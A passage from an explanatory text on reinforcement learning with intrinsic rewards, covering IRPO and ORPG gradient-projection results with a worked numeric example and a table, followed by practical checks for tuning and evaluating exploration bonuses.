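Cho and Tran tested IRPO on nine sparse-reward tasks with ten seeds each. It had the highest final performance in seven tasks, and one or two other methods matched it in the other two. The tests used five intrinsic updates and three to six intrinsic rewards. With six rewards, one update of the base policy takes 36 batches of runs, because each of the six copies needs five batches for training and one for evaluation. Methods such as PPO needed fewer samples in several tasks but usually ended with a lower return.

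Two intrinsic updates led to poor final performance, while ten used more samples without improving the result. Replacing the intrinsic rewards with the outputs of a random network hurt performance in one maze. In another maze, average performance changed little, but the results varied more.

Cho and Tran also tried switching to the ordinary task gradient once the base policy started earning rewards. Both abrupt and gradual switches lowered final performance and made training less stable. The example above suggests why. The ordinary gradient would move the base policy from 1.39 to 0, which would put its copy at −0.82 instead of the optimum. A designer who wants to finish training on the task reward alone would probably do better to start that phase from the best copy.

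### Projecting away conflict with the task

A designer can also compute a separate gradient for each reward and change the bonus gradient only when it opposes the task. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, do this for language models with two rewards. Let g be the gradient of the main objective and h the gradient of the secondary one. If g · h is negative, they replace h with

h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g

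and add the result to g. Suppose g = (1, 0) and h = (−2, 1). Their plain sum, (−1, 1), would lower the main objective. The projection changes h to (0, 1), so the update becomes (1, 1), which raises the main objective as fast as g alone for a small step. When the gradients do not conflict, the method reduces the difference in their sizes, so that the larger one dominates less.

This protection can stop an exploration bonus from helping the learner escape a trap. In the blind two-state task at θ = 0.1, the task return has a slope of −5.4, while the entropy bonus has a positive slope that could lead the learner out. With only one parameter, the projection removes the bonus gradient completely, and the learner goes to θ = 0 as if there were no bonus. With more parameters, the bonus can still move the policy perpendicular to the task gradient, but it can't push directly against that gradient to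 cross a region of lower return. Where the task return is flat, its gradient is zero, so the full bonus gradient remains.

In one experiment, Fang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with correct answers as the main objective and answers of at most 4,000 tokens as the secondary one. They compared their method with GRPO, a standard algorithm that adds the rewards before computing an update. They did not test exploration bonuses in any of their experiments. The table shows averages over three runs.

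| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.5 | 3,165 |
| GRPO | 60.7 | 1,568 |
| Separate gradients, plain sum | 66.0 | 2,400 |
| Projection only | 66.2 | 2,448 |
| Size adjustment only | 65.5 | 2,457 |
| Projection and size adjustment | 66.7 | 2,554 |

Projection alone added 0.1 points to the plain sum, less than the variation between runs, but it added 1.2 points when combined with the size adjustment. The largest difference is between GRPO and the plain sum of separate gradients, which uses no projection. All the versions with separate gradients compared lengths only among correct answers, so a short wrong answer earned nothing for being short. This safeguard, which also worked for diversity bonuses, may explain much of the difference.

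### Checks for a practitioner

A designer should log the extrinsic and intrinsic returns separately, in their original units, because the combined return can rise while the extrinsic return falls, and normalisation can hide the change. Forbes and colleagues estimate the extrinsic and intrinsic values with separate networks, and in such a system the extra logging adds almost no overhead.

Comparison with a run on the task reward alone shows whether the bonus helps. Both runs should have the same number of environment steps, normalisation and amount of tuning. A constant bonus, like the one Zheng and colleagues used, is a useful second comparison. If it works as well as the intrinsic reward, the content of the intrinsic reward probably does not matter.

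Near the end of training, the designer can try the bonus-removal test described above for E3B and compare it with a second run that starts from the same saved policy and keeps the bonus. If the task return stays level without the bonus, the policy could be at the intended optimum, at a worse one or on a plateau. A fall in the return suggests a problem with learning, because exact gradient ascent on the task return cannot lower it if the steps are small enough. The value estimates still include future bonuses at first, so the run without the bonus has to be long enough for them to adjust.

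The designer should also test a wide range of weights, for example 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 after normalisation, with several seeds at each. The useful range can differ greatly even between similar tasks, as it did for the walking robots. If 30 per cent of runs succeed at some weight, five seeds will all fail about 17 per cent of the time, and ten seeds about 3 per cent. The designer should report every run, since an average can hide a split between runs that solved the task and runs that stalled.

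The best weight in such a search owes its score partly to luck, so it needs a further test on new seeds. If the task return is similar across a tenfold range of weights, the exact choice matters little. If the return is high at only one weight, a small change in the scale of either reward could undo the gain.
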